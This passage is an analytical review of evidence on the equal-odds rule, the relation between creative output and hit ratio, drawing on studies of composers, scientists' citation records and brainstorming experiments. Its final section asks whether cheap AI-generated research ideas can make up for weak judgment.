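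The loss of minor works can also hide a real trend within a career. Early works are probably most at risk, because they were written before anyone thought the composer's manuscripts worth keeping. If a composer writes 50 early works with 10 hits and 50 late works with 15 hits, the true hit ratio rises from 20% to 30%. But if 17 of the early misses are lost, the ratio for the surviving early works is also about 30%, and the career shows no improvement. Kozbelt's result held when he added the lost works that he could date, but this check could not include works that left no record.

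Data on musical themes have a similar problem. Simonton (1980), in *Thematic fame, melodic originality, and musical zeitgeist*, took 15,618 themes by 479 composers from published dictionaries of melodies. Editors had selected the melodies in these dictionaries, so a hit ratio calculated from them compares famous melodies with less famous ones and leaves out most of the failures.

Later popularity is also an imperfect measure of success. Kozbelt defends it by arguing that different measures of composers' influence agree very closely, which makes it unlikely that one eccentric critic determined the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the measures are not independent: record companies, concert programmers and writers of reference books influence one another. A composer's fame may also help the late works more than the early ones. Orchestras were already eager to perform whatever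 Verdi wrote in old age, and a work that reaches more listeners has a better chance of lasting. Hit ratios could then rise with age even if the music did not improve.

Most of these studies also start with people who are already famous, which can distort the comparison between prolific and unprolific creators even when the records are complete. Suppose every work in a field has a 1-in-30 chance of being a hit, and a historian includes only people with at least one hit. Nearly everyone with 300 works will qualify, and their average hit ratio will be 3.3%, the true rate. About half of those with 20 works will have no hits and be left out, and the rest will average 6.8%. The historian will conclude that people who produce less do better work, although every work had the same chance of being a hit.

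The same bias can make the rule look true when it is false. If prolific people had higher hit ratios, leaving out unsuccessful people would raise the apparent ratios of the least productive and could cancel the difference. Enlarging a sample of famous people would not help, because it would still omit those who produced work but had no success with it.

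## Evidence from publication and citation records

Publication and citation databases cover thousands or even millions of people, including the forgotten researchers whom biographical studies miss, so they give a fairer test of whether prolific people have higher or lower hit ratios. However, some of the most detailed statistical work concerns a small group of surgeons.

### Fifty neurosurgeons and the test of strict equal odds

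Forthmann and Dumas measured the output of their 50 neurosurgeons by counting each surgeon's first-author papers. Output correlated at 0.61 with total citations and at 0.86 with the number of papers cited at least once. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because cited papers are part of total output.

The spread of results is more informative, and it widened with output, as the baseline predicts. Each additional paper was associated with 5.6 more citations along a line fitted near the top of the distribution, but only 1.3 more along a line fitted near the bottom. For the number of cited papers, the slopes were 0.63 and 0.30.

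Forthmann and Dumas also compared several models by how well each should predict new data. A line forced to start at zero, as the baseline requires, did slightly but reliably better than one free to start elsewhere. A model in which only luck separated surgeons with equal output did much worse than one that gave each surgeon his own hit ratio. When the measure was citations, this was partly because one famous paper can bring in hundreds, which makes even equally able people look very different. But the luck-only model also did worse when the measure was cited papers, where a famous paper counts only once, so the surgeons did differ in their hit ratios. It is less clear whether those ratios rose a little with output, because fifty people are too few to rule out a modest trend and all of them were eminent.

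Forthmann and colleagues designed their test of strict equal odds to work on the summary figures in older publications. If each work succeeds independently with the same probability ρ, the variance of hits (the square of the standard deviation) among people with T works is:

ρ(1 − ρ)T

For a whole sample, T becomes the average output. This is compared with the variance in hits that output does not account for, which equals the total variance of hits multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between hits and output.

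If the observed variance is well below expected, papers do not have independent chances of becoming hits. For example, if everyone in a field had exactly one great idea, each person would have one hit whether they published 20 papers or 200.

A variance in hit counts well above the expected one usually means that people's hit ratios differ. But the variance also rises when a person's successes come in clusters, even if everyone has the same long-run ratio.

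### Comparing prolific researchers with others

In the large databases, a hit is usually a paper whose citations put it in the top few per cent of its field and year, which is an imperfect sign of influence. Waltman, van Eck and Wouters (2013), in *Counting publications and citations*, illustrate the problem with an invented field in which a tenth of papers are influential. Influential papers have a 30% chance of being highly cited, and other papers have a chance of about 8% because authors choose many references casually. A researcher with 100 influential papers can then expect 30 hits, while one with 500 papers of no influence can expect 39. Their recorded hit ratios are 30% and 8%, although the true ratios are 100% and zero. Random citation therefore makes researchers look more alike than they are and can hide part of any real link between hit ratio and output.

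Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016), in *Quantity and/or Quality?*, examined about 48,000 researchers with Swedish addresses, who published 74,000 papers between 2008 and 2011. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in roughly the top 3.5% of its field by citations. They grouped the researchers by number of papers and reported the average number of hits per researcher in each group. Dividing that average by the midpoint of the group's paper range gives the approximate hit ratios below. The last column gives the pattern Sandström and van den Besselaar saw in their chart, which also covers researchers with more than 16 papers.

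| Field | 1 paper | 2 papers | 3–4 papers | 5–8 papers | 9–16 papers | Pattern reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and food | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% | Constant |
| Biology and environment | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 5.3% | Constant |
| Life and medical sciences | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | Rising |
| Chemistry, physics and engineering | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% | Rising |
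| Psychology and education | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.5% | Rising |
| Sociology, economics and politics | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 4.5% | Falling at the top |
| Computer science and mathematics | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% | Ceiling |
| Humanities | 1.0% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 2.6% | – | Ceiling |

These ratios are rough, especially for people with one or two papers, because the published averages are rounded to two decimal places. They still do not always match the reported pattern. In biology, the ratio rises steadily to about 6% among people with 17 to 32 papers. In chemistry, physics and engineering, people with 9 to 16 papers did no better per paper than people with one, so any rise must come from the few who published even more. A chart of hit counts can mislead because each class has about twice the output of the one before, so hits should roughly double at each step even when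 the ratio is flat.

The ceiling is easier to see in computer science and mathematics, where people with 9 to 16 papers averaged as many hits as people with 5 to 8, so they had only about half as many hits per paper. Sandström and van den Besselaar suggest that researchers in this field, the humanities and the social sciences also write for the public and for professionals, who do not cite them in journals.

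Across all fields, the most productive 6.3% of the Swedish researchers had 37% of the papers but 53% of those in the top 1%. Their papers were therefore almost twice as likely as other papers to reach the top 1%. This clearly departs from the equal-odds rule, though the departure is small compared with the differences in output.

The correlation between output and hits rose as the definition of a hit loosened, from about 0.5 for top-1% papers to 0.58 for the top 3.5%, 0.78 for the top 10% and 0.88 for the top 37%. Chance produces much the same pattern. The researchers averaged about four papers each. If the standard deviation was six and every paper had the same chance of success, the correlations would be 0.29, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.92. Rare hits depend more on luck, so the lower correlation for top-1% papers does not mean that output matters less for great work than for good work.

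Prolific researchers in Italy have a similar advantage. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2010) covers more than 26,000 university scientists over five years. Their total citations, adjusted for field and year, were proportional to output raised to the power 1.248. At that rate, a scientist with twice as many papers has 2.4 times as many citations, or 19% more per paper. The exponent was above 1 in all nine areas of science, from 1.17 in mathematics and computer science to 1.28 in chemistry.

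Part of this result could be an artefact of the method. Suppose nine papers in ten receive one citation, the tenth receives 11, and luck alone decides which. The average is two citations per paper, but most people with a single paper will have one, while nearly everyone with 100 papers will average about two. Abramo and his colleagues fitted their line to logarithms, which give more weight to typical results than to rare large ones. This method would find that prolific people do better per paper even if only luck determined citations.

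Another of their measures largely avoids the problem by giving each paper a percentile rank among papers from the same field and year, so that one very highly cited paper could not dominate a scientist's average. By this measure, the most productive tenth of scientists averaged almost 21 percentile points higher than their colleagues, and they were ahead in 160 of 165 specialities. Prolific Italian scientists' papers were therefore better cited on average.

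*How Many Is Too Many?* (Larivière and Costas, 2016) is by far the largest study, covering 28 million people who published their first paper between 1980 and 2013. A hit was a paper in the top 1% of its field and year, so the average ratio of hits to papers is 1%. Among medical and life scientists who started in 1981–85, those with fewer than ten papers generally had ratios below 1%, while those with more than 200 had ratios of 2% to 3%. The ratio also rose with output in the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities.

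Larivière and Costas report that output accounts for 83% of the variation in hit ratio among the older medical and life scientists. That figure is for the average ratios of large groups of scientists with the same number of papers. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so output predicts any one scientist's ratio far less accurately.

The pattern was different for people who started in 2009–13. In medicine and the life sciences, the hit ratio rose with output up to about 15 papers and then fell, and people with more than 30 had lower ratios. It also fell at high output in the social sciences and humanities. In the natural sciences it kept rising, and some groups with more than 40 papers had five to seven times the average ratio. Larivière and Costas suspect that young researchers without permanent jobs cannot risk being selective. But these careers were at most five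 years long, so 30 papers meant at least six a year, an exceptional pace, whereas the older group could reach 30 at one a year.

Total output depends on both how fast people publish and how long their careers last. When Larivière and Costas sorted people by papers per year instead, the hit ratio in medicine and the natural sciences levelled off at about ten papers a year. In the humanities, people with less than one paper a year had the highest ratio. Some of the advantage of people with long publication lists therefore comes from decades spent in research.

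### Comparing scientists with themselves

Critics of the pressure to publish fear that publishing more makes each paper worse. Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, tested whether scientists' papers were better or worse in years when they published more, using almost 195,000 papers by 1,629 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. For pairs of adjacent years in each career, they checked whether the best, worst and average paper had more citations in the year with more papers.

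Michalska-Smith and Allesina found that a scientist's best paper from a busy year usually had more citations than the best from a quiet year, and the worst had fewer. The average citation count was equally likely to be higher in either year. When they randomly shuffled each scientist's citation counts among that scientist's papers, which removes any real link between output and quality, the results were nearly the same. The best and worst papers were more extreme in busy years because those years contained more draws from the same distribution.

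In most comparisons, papers from busy years did slightly worse in the real records than in the shuffled ones, which suggests a small trade-off between quantity and quality. For average citations in adjacent years, the real and shuffled distributions never differed by more than eight percentage points. The study supports the equal-odds rule well, but only for elite scientists and ordinary year-to-year changes in their output.

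Comparing adjacent years cannot reveal a slow change in the chance of a hit over a lifetime. To look for one, researchers use the random-impact rule, under which a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from first to last. Williams, in *Predicting Scientific Success*, describes the 2016 study in which Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported the rule, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) confirms it for other creative fields. Because the test counts papers instead of years, it is not affected by scientists publishing more in mid-career. It is also fairly sensitive. If the chance of a hit doubled halfway through the sequence, the best paper would fall in the second half two-thirds of the time, which would be obvious in data on thousands of careers.

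Sinatra's group explained the rule with a model in which a paper's impact is Q × p. Here p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone in a field. Q is specific to each person and stays constant throughout their career. Someone with a high Q needs less luck to pass any given threshold, so they have a higher hit ratio. The ratio therefore stays flat within a career while differing lastingly between people, as the baseline allows. According to Williams, ten papers can be enough to estimate Q.

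The random-impact rule describes the average position of the best paper across many careers, so a single career can still have good and bad periods. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models these periods by letting Q rise for a while. In *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), Li, Yin and colleagues looked for such streaks in the careers of 545 Nobel laureates. A typical scientist has one streak of about 3.7 years, while the laureates had nearly two on average, with a typical length of about 5.2 years. The laureates' streaks could begin anywhere in the sequence of papers, and their output did not detectably change during them. So a scientist can have several hits in a few years without publishing any faster, even if the ratio shows no trend over the whole career.

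Once Li and colleagues removed the laureates' prize-winning papers, the best of the remaining papers were equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence, as the random-impact rule predicts. The prize-winning papers tended to come early, which seems to contradict the rule, but Li and colleagues attribute this to selection. The science prizes are not awarded after death, so people who make their discovery early have more time to win.

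American academics are a more serious exception. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 faculty members for the five years before and after they received tenure, a permanent post. They counted papers in the top 5% of their field and year as hits. The hit ratio was higher before tenure than after, and a researcher's most cited paper tended to come early. Comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system followed the random-impact rule.

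In laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, faculty members kept publishing after tenure at about the rate they had reached just before it, but a smaller share of their papers were hits, so falling output does not explain the decline. They also took up more novel and risky topics. Tripodi and colleagues cannot say how much of the decline came from this and how much from weaker incentives. Either way, the hit ratio changed with people's circumstances, which a simple chance model would not predict.

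### Why prolific people have higher hit ratios

Prolific scientists generally do better work per paper than others, but scientists' papers do not seem to be better in years when they publish more. The advantage therefore probably comes from something about prolific scientists or their positions, not from publishing more.

Ability is the obvious possible explanation, because someone who finds good problems and solves them quickly will publish more papers and better ones. Li and colleagues found that in their first five years of publishing, future Nobel laureates produced almost twice as many papers as scientists in a comparison group, and top-1% papers at more than six times the rate. Higher output accounts for only a factor of two in the difference in top-1% papers. A large gap remained after the researchers excluded laureates who had published their prize-winning work in that period. However,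 the laureates are an extreme case, and early success may also depend on a good laboratory or a well-connected supervisor.

Productivity is also persistent. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) report that most highly productive assistant and associate professors remained highly productive after promotion. Lasting differences in ability could explain this, but cumulative advantage could explain it equally well: early success brings money, assistants and attention, which lead to more papers and more citations. Larivière and Costas favour this second explanation. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and argues that differences in talent may not be needed at all. In its basic model, authors cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations get more. According to the paper, an extended version could also explain why some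 scientists have many highly cited papers.

The random-impact rule suggests that fame does not greatly increase citations. If it did, scientists' later papers should have an advantage, and their most cited papers should come late. Fame could still matter if the quality of scientists' work declined about as fast as their reputation grew, but that would be quite a coincidence. The Nobel Prize gives a direct test, since few events make a scientist more famous. Citations per paper fell by 11% in the year after the prize and took about four years to recover. Laureates often changed topic at that point, so fame may have had some effect, but one too weak to make up for whatever else had changed. Cumulative advantage may work more through grants and staff, which raise output, than through citations to each paper.

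Co-authorship complicates all of these comparisons because one successful paper counts as a hit for everyone who signed it, which often makes researchers' records look more alike. A doctoral student who publishes once, with a famous supervisor, may end up with a hit ratio of 100%. The effect is most extreme in physics, where some papers have more than a thousand authors. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2014), in *Are the authors of highly-cited articles also the most productive ones?*, found that the less productive half of Italian physicists had 14.7% of the authorships of highly cited papers, while the less productive half in every other area had less than 6%. This shows how widely large teams spread their hits, but the study cannot test the equal-odds rule because it measured productivity partly by citations.

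Co-authorship can also inflate the apparent advantage of prolific researchers, because larger teams tend to write papers with more citations and the head of a large laboratory signs many of them. One remedy is fractional counting, which credits each author of a four-author paper with a quarter of a paper. When Sandström and van den Besselaar used it, the most productive 6.3% of researchers had 47% of the top-1% papers instead of 53%. In the 2010 Italian study, choosing the most productive tenth by fractional output reduced their lead from about 21 percentile points to 18. Most of the lead remained, but dividing the credit does not remove the extra citations that a large team may attract.

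Finally, a rising ratio could come from who stays in research. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports a study in which less innovative scientists were more likely to leave the profession. Such departures can link output to hit ratio even if everyone is equally good. Suppose every paper has a 1-in-30 chance of being a hit, everyone publishes ten papers, and only those with at least one hit stay to publish 40 more. Those who stay average a 5% hit ratio, compared with zero for those who leave, because their early luck remains in their records.

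This effect weakens as careers get longer, because later papers dilute the early luck. If each paper has a 1% chance of being a hit and only people with a hit among their first ten papers continue, an average of 1.5% of the papers by those who reach 200 will be hits. Larivière and Costas found 2% to 3% among medical and life scientists with more than 200 papers. Early luck could therefore explain much of the difference between people with two papers and people with 20, but not the high hit ratios of the most prolific. Those probably reflect lasting differences in ability, resources or team size, and citation records alone cannot show how much each contributes.

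### The part of the rule that holds

For scientists, the evidence supports the equal-odds rule better within careers than between people. A scientist's hit ratio shows no general trend from earlier to later papers, apart from hot streaks and the decline after tenure. But the ratios of Kozbelt's composers rose with age, so the rule may not apply equally to science and music.

Across people, the number of hits rises with output in nearly every field, usually at least in proportion. But contrary to the rule, the hit ratio often varies with output. In many fields the most prolific researchers have perhaps twice the hit ratio of the least prolific, while in a few fields, and among some young researchers who publish very fast, the ratio falls at the highest levels of output. Strict equal odds is false, because people with the same output differ in their hit ratios.

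No investigator assigned these researchers to publish more. The closest thing to such an experiment came in the 1990s, when Australia funded universities according to how many papers they published, with little regard to quality. Abramo and colleagues (2010) report that output rose between 1990 and 1998 while the relative quality of Australian papers fell. Larivière and Costas add that much of the growth was in journals that accepted papers easily and had less impact. One country's experience cannot rule out other causes. Still, a policy that rewards volume can lower the average hit ratio even if prolific scientists have high ones, because the additional papers may be ones that scientists would not otherwise have written.

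## Experiments in which people produce more ideas

Laboratory researchers can have many people produce ideas for the same task and have judges rate every idea, including the bad ones that a composer would have thrown away. Some experiments also change how many ideas people produce by randomly assigning them to different instructions or working conditions. The drawback is that each idea takes very little work. A person can think of a new use for a brick in seconds and loses nothing by abandoning it, so it is closer to one of Campbell's thought trials than to a finished paper.

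### Tests of divergent thinking

In divergent-thinking tests, people give many answers to a question with no single right answer. In the alternate uses test, for example, they list unusual uses for an object such as a brick or a shoe. Researchers call the number of answers fluency. To measure quality, they have judges rate the answers for creativity, often on a scale from 1 to 5.

The result depends on how researchers combine the ratings. *On the Measurement of Ideation Quality* (Reinig, Briggs and Nunamaker, 2007) examines four measures: the number of ideas, the sum of their ratings, the average rating and the number of good ideas. The sum can be high just because there are many ideas, since ten ideas rated 1 add up to as much as two rated 5. The number of good ideas corresponds to the number of hits. The average rating gives a rougher test of the rule, because if the rule holds, people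 with many ideas should have about the same average as people with few.

For *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity* (2015), Jung, Wertz and colleagues showed six abstract designs to 246 people aged 16 to 31. The participants had 45 seconds per design to write down everything it brought to mind. Three judges scored each person's answers as a whole for creativity, from 1 to 5. The number of answers a person gave (fluency) correlated at 0.73 with this score, which Jung and colleagues call compelling support for the equal-odds rule.

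The correlation supports the rule less strongly than that, because a single score for a whole list doesn't show how many of its answers were good. The judges may have been impressed by lists with several clever answers, which longer lists had more chances to include. But if they scored the typical answer, the correlation would contradict the rule, because people who gave more answers would also have had better ones on average.

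Jung and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. People with a larger left frontal pole, at the front of the brain, tended to score higher for both fluency and creativity. However, the statistical models accounted for only 15% of the variation in fluency and 9% in creativity, and the researchers tested 80 brain measures against each score without fully correcting for chance findings. Even a firm result would only help explain why some people have more ideas than others, and wouldn't show that the share of good ideas is constant.

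In *Not Quite Equal Odds*, Friis-Olivarius and Christensen (2019) gave 154 graduate students in Copenhagen the alternate uses test, with three minutes for each of five objects. Judges rated the creativity of each answer separately, and the researchers averaged each student's ratings. This average correlated at 0.32 with the number of answers a student gave, so students with more ideas also tended to have slightly better ones, contrary to the equal-odds rule.

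The relationship between how many ideas students had and the ideas' average quality seemed to depend on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity and imagination. Among the least open third of students, those with more ideas had no higher average quality, as the rule predicts. Among the most open third, average quality rose steeply with the number of ideas. The effect of openness on this relationship was small, however. Including it in the model raised the share of variation in quality explained from 27% to 29%.

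Both studies are correlational, like the studies of scientists, so they cannot show whether a student who listed five uses for a brick would have had more good ideas if pressed to list ten.

### Whether later ideas are better

The belief that people should aim for quantity owes much to Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming. In a book first published in 1953, he called it "almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality in ideation". His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome strange ones, build on earlier ones and leave all criticism until later. He also expected the second half of a session to yield more good ideas than the first, an improvement that the equal-odds rule does not predict.

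Some evidence supports Osborn's view when the aim is originality. In *To create or to recall*, people worked on divergent-thinking tasks for 60 seconds at a time. At first they mostly gave ideas they remembered from elsewhere. Later they relied more on ideas they made up on the spot, which raters judged more creative. They also produced fewer ideas as the time went on.

Results differ when ideas also have to solve a problem. In *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation* (Reinig and Briggs, 2008), 14 groups of five students spent 40 minutes typing suggestions into linked computers for how to rescue a business school with overcrowded classes and declining teaching. Two experts rated each idea from 1 to 4. A 4 meant that the idea would be easy to carry out and would solve the problems completely without causing new ones. Only 35 of the 527 ideas received a 4.

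In all 14 sessions, top-rated ideas came at a falling rate as the list grew. The number of good ideas was roughly proportional to the square root of the total, so doubling the number of ideas raised the number of good ones by only about 41%. In one session with 48 ideas, the fitted curve for ideas rated 3 or 4 was:

good ideas = 1.062 × √(total ideas)

This gives 5.2 good ideas among the first 24 and only 2.2 among the next 24.

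Standard significance tests overstate the strength of this result, because each point on a cumulative curve includes all the ideas before it. But chance alone should bend the curves upwards about as often as downwards, and for top-rated ideas all 14 curves bent the same way.

The table uses the published counts to compare the seven groups with the fewest ideas to the seven with the most. Each percentage is a share of all the ideas from that half of the groups.

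| | Seven groups with fewest ideas | Seven groups with most ideas |
|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 179 | 348 |
| Rated 4 | 18 (10%) | 17 (5%) |
| Rated 3 or 4 | 29 (16%) | 32 (9%) |
| Rated 2, 3 or 4 | 71 (40%) | 118 (34%) |

The more prolific groups produced almost twice as many ideas but no more top-rated ones. When a rating of 2 was enough for an idea to count as good, the number of good ideas rose much more nearly in proportion to the total. Fourteen groups are too few for precise estimates, and one group had five top-rated ideas in a list of only 18. Even so, the figures suggest that extra ideas increase the number of fairly good ideas more than the number of excellent ones.

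Reinig and Briggs offer two explanations for diminishing returns. People get stuck in one line of thought and produce variations on it, and some problems have only a few good solutions, which people soon find. The second explanation applies better to a business school's timetable than to naming a bridge, since there may be countless good names. Many brainstorming experiments last 15 minutes or less, which may be too short for returns to fall noticeably.

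Exploring one part of a problem in depth can also help people reach original solutions. Rietzschel (2005) contrasts this idea with Simonton's chance account in *From Quantity to Quality*. In three experiments, he found that people who had many ideas about one part of a problem also had more original ideas about that part. Obvious answers come to mind first, so people who keep going have to look further.

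### Raising output on purpose

In several experiments that Rietzschel reviews, people told to produce as many ideas as possible produced more than people given no such instruction. In 1991 Shalley asked people to solve a fictional steel company's problems and set goals for quantity, creativity or both. The quantity goals raised the number of solutions, and the creativity goals made the solutions more creative.

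In a 1975 experiment, Harrington kept output fixed by asking everyone for six uses of a familiar object. He asked half the participants for creative uses and the others simply for different ones. The first group gave more creative uses and fewer uncreative ones. People can therefore raise their hit ratio without producing more when they are asked to be creative.

Researchers can also change output by having people work alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, describe an experiment in which some participants brainstormed for 12 minutes in groups of four and others did so alone. The researchers pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates only once. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups' lists. Osborn had predicted the opposite, that people would have twice as many ideas in a group.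 Later work suggests that groups produce fewer ideas mainly because only one member can speak at a time, and the others forget their ideas while they wait.

The most useful figures on whether good ideas increase in proportion to total ideas come from an experiment in Rietzschel's thesis, also published as Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), *Productivity is not enough*. He randomly assigned 138 Amsterdam students, in sets of three, to work together or alone on ways to improve the teaching of psychology. Some had 30 minutes to produce ideas and then 30 minutes to choose the best. Others had one hour for both and could divide it as they liked. An idea counted as good if a rater scored it above average for both originality and feasibility. The last column of the table shows the hit ratio.

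| Working arrangement | Ideas per set of three | Good ideas per set | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, two separate half-hours | 28.8 | 3.8 | 13% |
| Together, one hour for both | 25.9 | 4.7 | 18% |
| Alone, two separate half-hours | 46.4 | 10.4 | 22% |
| Alone, one hour for both | 67.7 | 15.8 | 23% |

Overall, students who worked alone produced twice as many ideas as the groups and three times as many good ones. The equal-odds rule predicts only twice as many good ones, but working alone changes more than the number of ideas. For example, nobody else is there to make a student feel foolish about an odd suggestion.

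The difference between the two timetables is a better test. Among students who worked alone, those with one hour for both tasks had 46% more ideas and 52% more good ideas, so the hit ratio barely changed. Rietzschel thinks they tried harder because they knew they would soon need good ideas to choose from. They also spent more time producing ideas. Either way, he assigned the timetables at random, so the change of timetable caused the increase in output.

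This result supports the rule only for a low threshold for a good idea. The average scores were about 1.5 out of 5 for originality and 3.8 for feasibility, so an idea that scored 2 for originality and 4 for feasibility counted as good. The business-school groups also came closest to proportional returns when the threshold was lowest.

Popular writers more often cite the story of a pottery class. In *Art & Fear*, David Bayles and Ted Orland tell of a teacher who graded half of the class by the total weight of their pots and the other half on a single pot, which had to be perfect. The best pots all came from the students graded by weight. James Clear, who retells the story in *Atomic Habits*, reports that Orland confirmed to him that it was based on Jerry Uelsmann's photography class at the University of Florida, and that Orland had changed the photographs to pots.

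Something like this probably did happen in a classroom, but nobody seems to have published the students' numbers, their grades or the judges' ratings, so the story is an anecdote rather than an experiment. Its claim also differs from the equal-odds rule. In the story, the students graded by weight did better because they learned from their mistakes, so their later pots should have had a higher chance of success than their earlier ones.

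In the experiments with real data, getting people to produce more ideas usually yields more good ones, and the increase can be proportional when sessions are short and the standard is modest. For excellent solutions to a difficult problem, the gain is probably much less than proportional. No experiment of this kind shows what would happen if a scientist had to write twice as many papers, each of which takes months.

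### The best idea and the chosen idea

Most organisations would rather have a few excellent ideas than many fairly good ones. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, therefore judged groups by the quality of the best ideas they identified. That quality depends on how many ideas a group has, how good they are on average, how much they vary in quality and how well the group can recognise the best. Groups whose members worked alone before meeting had more and better ideas than groups that worked together throughout, and were better at recognising their best. Building on other people's ideas, as Osborn recommended, did not produce more or better ideas.

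Producing more ideas raises the expected quality of the best one, but each extra idea adds less than the one before. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 will be 1.87 above and the best of 40 will be 2.16 above. If a group kept to 10 ideas but increased the spread in their quality by a quarter, the best would on average be 1.92 of the original standard deviations above the mean. A group could therefore gain slightly more from bolder ideas than from twice as many ordinary ones.

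A group that produces more ideas gains nothing if it then chooses the wrong one. The Amsterdam students in Rietzschel's experiment had to choose their four best ideas, and on average the ideas they chose were no better than the ideas on the full list. The number of good ideas on a list was almost unrelated to the originality of the chosen ideas (a correlation of 0.02) or their feasibility (0.09). The students were still satisfied with their choices.

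One possible reason is that nobody had told them what "best" meant. Rietzschel gave 30 other students lists from the experiment and told half of them to look for originality and feasibility, but that half chose no better than the rest. In another experiment, 55 students each picked the best of their own ideas. Some first had to cross out the weak ones. They kept more ideas under consideration as a result, but their final choice was no better. These samples were small, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

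A larger experiment gives a better explanation: students could recognise original ideas but did not choose them unless asked for creative ones. Rietzschel gave 85 students the same list of 50 ideas, which had an average originality of 2.18 out of 5. Students asked to choose the "best" ideas picked ones that averaged 1.96, while those asked for the "most creative" picked ones that averaged 2.78. The students' own ratings of the 50 ideas agreed closely with those of trained raters. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) also reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

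The students therefore chose poorly partly because they and the researchers disagreed about what makes an idea good. A student who picks a practical change she would like to see in her own course may be choosing well by her own standard, but a researcher who cares about originality will still give her a low score.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In a 2003 experiment by Putman and Paulus, people produced ideas either alone or in groups of three, then chose the best five in groups. Those who had worked alone produced more ideas and chose more original ones, so some of the benefit of higher output survived the selection. Faure found no such benefit in a similar 2004 experiment.

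People may also trust the feeling of sudden insight too much. According to *The Aha! Glow*, which combines diaries kept by writers and physicists with laboratory tests, this feeling was a reliable sign of quality for physicists and in puzzles with a right answer. In open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, the feeling is little help in judging ideas, and people gave it more weight than it deserved.

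Poor selection can cancel the whole gain from higher output. Among the Amsterdam students who worked alone, those given one hour for both tasks had 50% more good ideas than those given separate half-hours. But the favourite ideas of both sets of students scored about 1.5 for originality, and the more productive students' favourites scored 3.8 for feasibility, compared with 3.9 for the other students' favourites.

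## Does the rule show that volume can replace judgment?

Extra ideas did little to help the Amsterdam students once they had to choose their favourites, but some AI researchers hope that volume can make up for weak judgment. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on one AI safety problem, proposing and testing ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Research taste is skill at judging, before the work is done, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. If experiments are cheap enough, AI systems might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen directly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that if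 taste means only picking directions that turn out well, research may need diversity rather than taste.

The equal-odds rule seems to support this hope, because an AI system can make far more attempts than a person. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A producer's hit ratio does not depend on how much they produce.
2. This remains true when someone deliberately raises output.
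3. An AI system has a hit ratio above zero, which stays constant as attempts multiply.
4. AI attempts are cheap.
5. People or machines can recognise the hits cheaply.

The historical and citation studies provide evidence mainly about the first premise. The other premises concern costs, AI systems and the effect of deliberately producing more, and the careers of composers and chemists tell us little about these. The case for volume could also hold without the equal-odds rule. If every independent attempt has some fixed chance of success, enough attempts will almost certainly produce a hit, whatever the pattern among human creators.

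### Selection before release

Even if hit ratios are unrelated to output, the finding applies only to works that their makers chose to finish and release. In Simonton's account, as Hambrick summarizes it, selection happens at several levels. Creators choose among the ideas in their notebooks, people in the field choose among the finished products, and a few of those go on to influence other fields. Researchers who calculate hit ratios start counting after the first of these choices. Wen and colleagues similarly say that scientists today usually publish their final successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed.

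A constant hit ratio among released works cannot show that selection is worthless. Suppose one in 300 of a scientist's ideas would lead to a hit, and she can discard nine ideas in ten without ever discarding a hit. One in 30 of her papers then succeeds, whether she publishes 30 papers or 300. This record fits the rule, yet her judgment has made each paper ten times as likely to succeed. An AI system that had equally good ideas but turned all of them into papers would have a hit ratio of 1/300.

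The same error occurs in arguments about whether journals favour studies with positive results. Equal acceptance rates for positive and negative studies don't show that editors are unbiased, because authors decide what to submit. *Misunderstanding publication bias* gives an example in which authors submit a paper only if it has at least a 20% chance of acceptance. A positive study needs a quality score of about 46 to reach that chance, while a negative one needs about 66. At those scores, both kinds of study are equally likely to be accepted, even though the editors are strongly biased.

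Selection could even explain why hit ratios stay steady. Suppose scientists finish a paper only when they think it has a reasonable chance of success, and they all apply about the same standard. Someone with twice as many good ideas will publish twice as many papers, with about the same hit ratio. If a university orders its scientists to double their output, they can comply only by lowering their standard, and the ratio will fall.

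The rule also allows hit ratios to differ widely between producers, as Forthmann and Dumas found among neurosurgeons. An AI system's hit ratio could be far below a human researcher's and still be unrelated to how much the system produces. If the AI's ratio were 0.1% and the human's 5%, the AI would need 50 attempts for each human attempt to produce as many hits.

### Producing more on purpose

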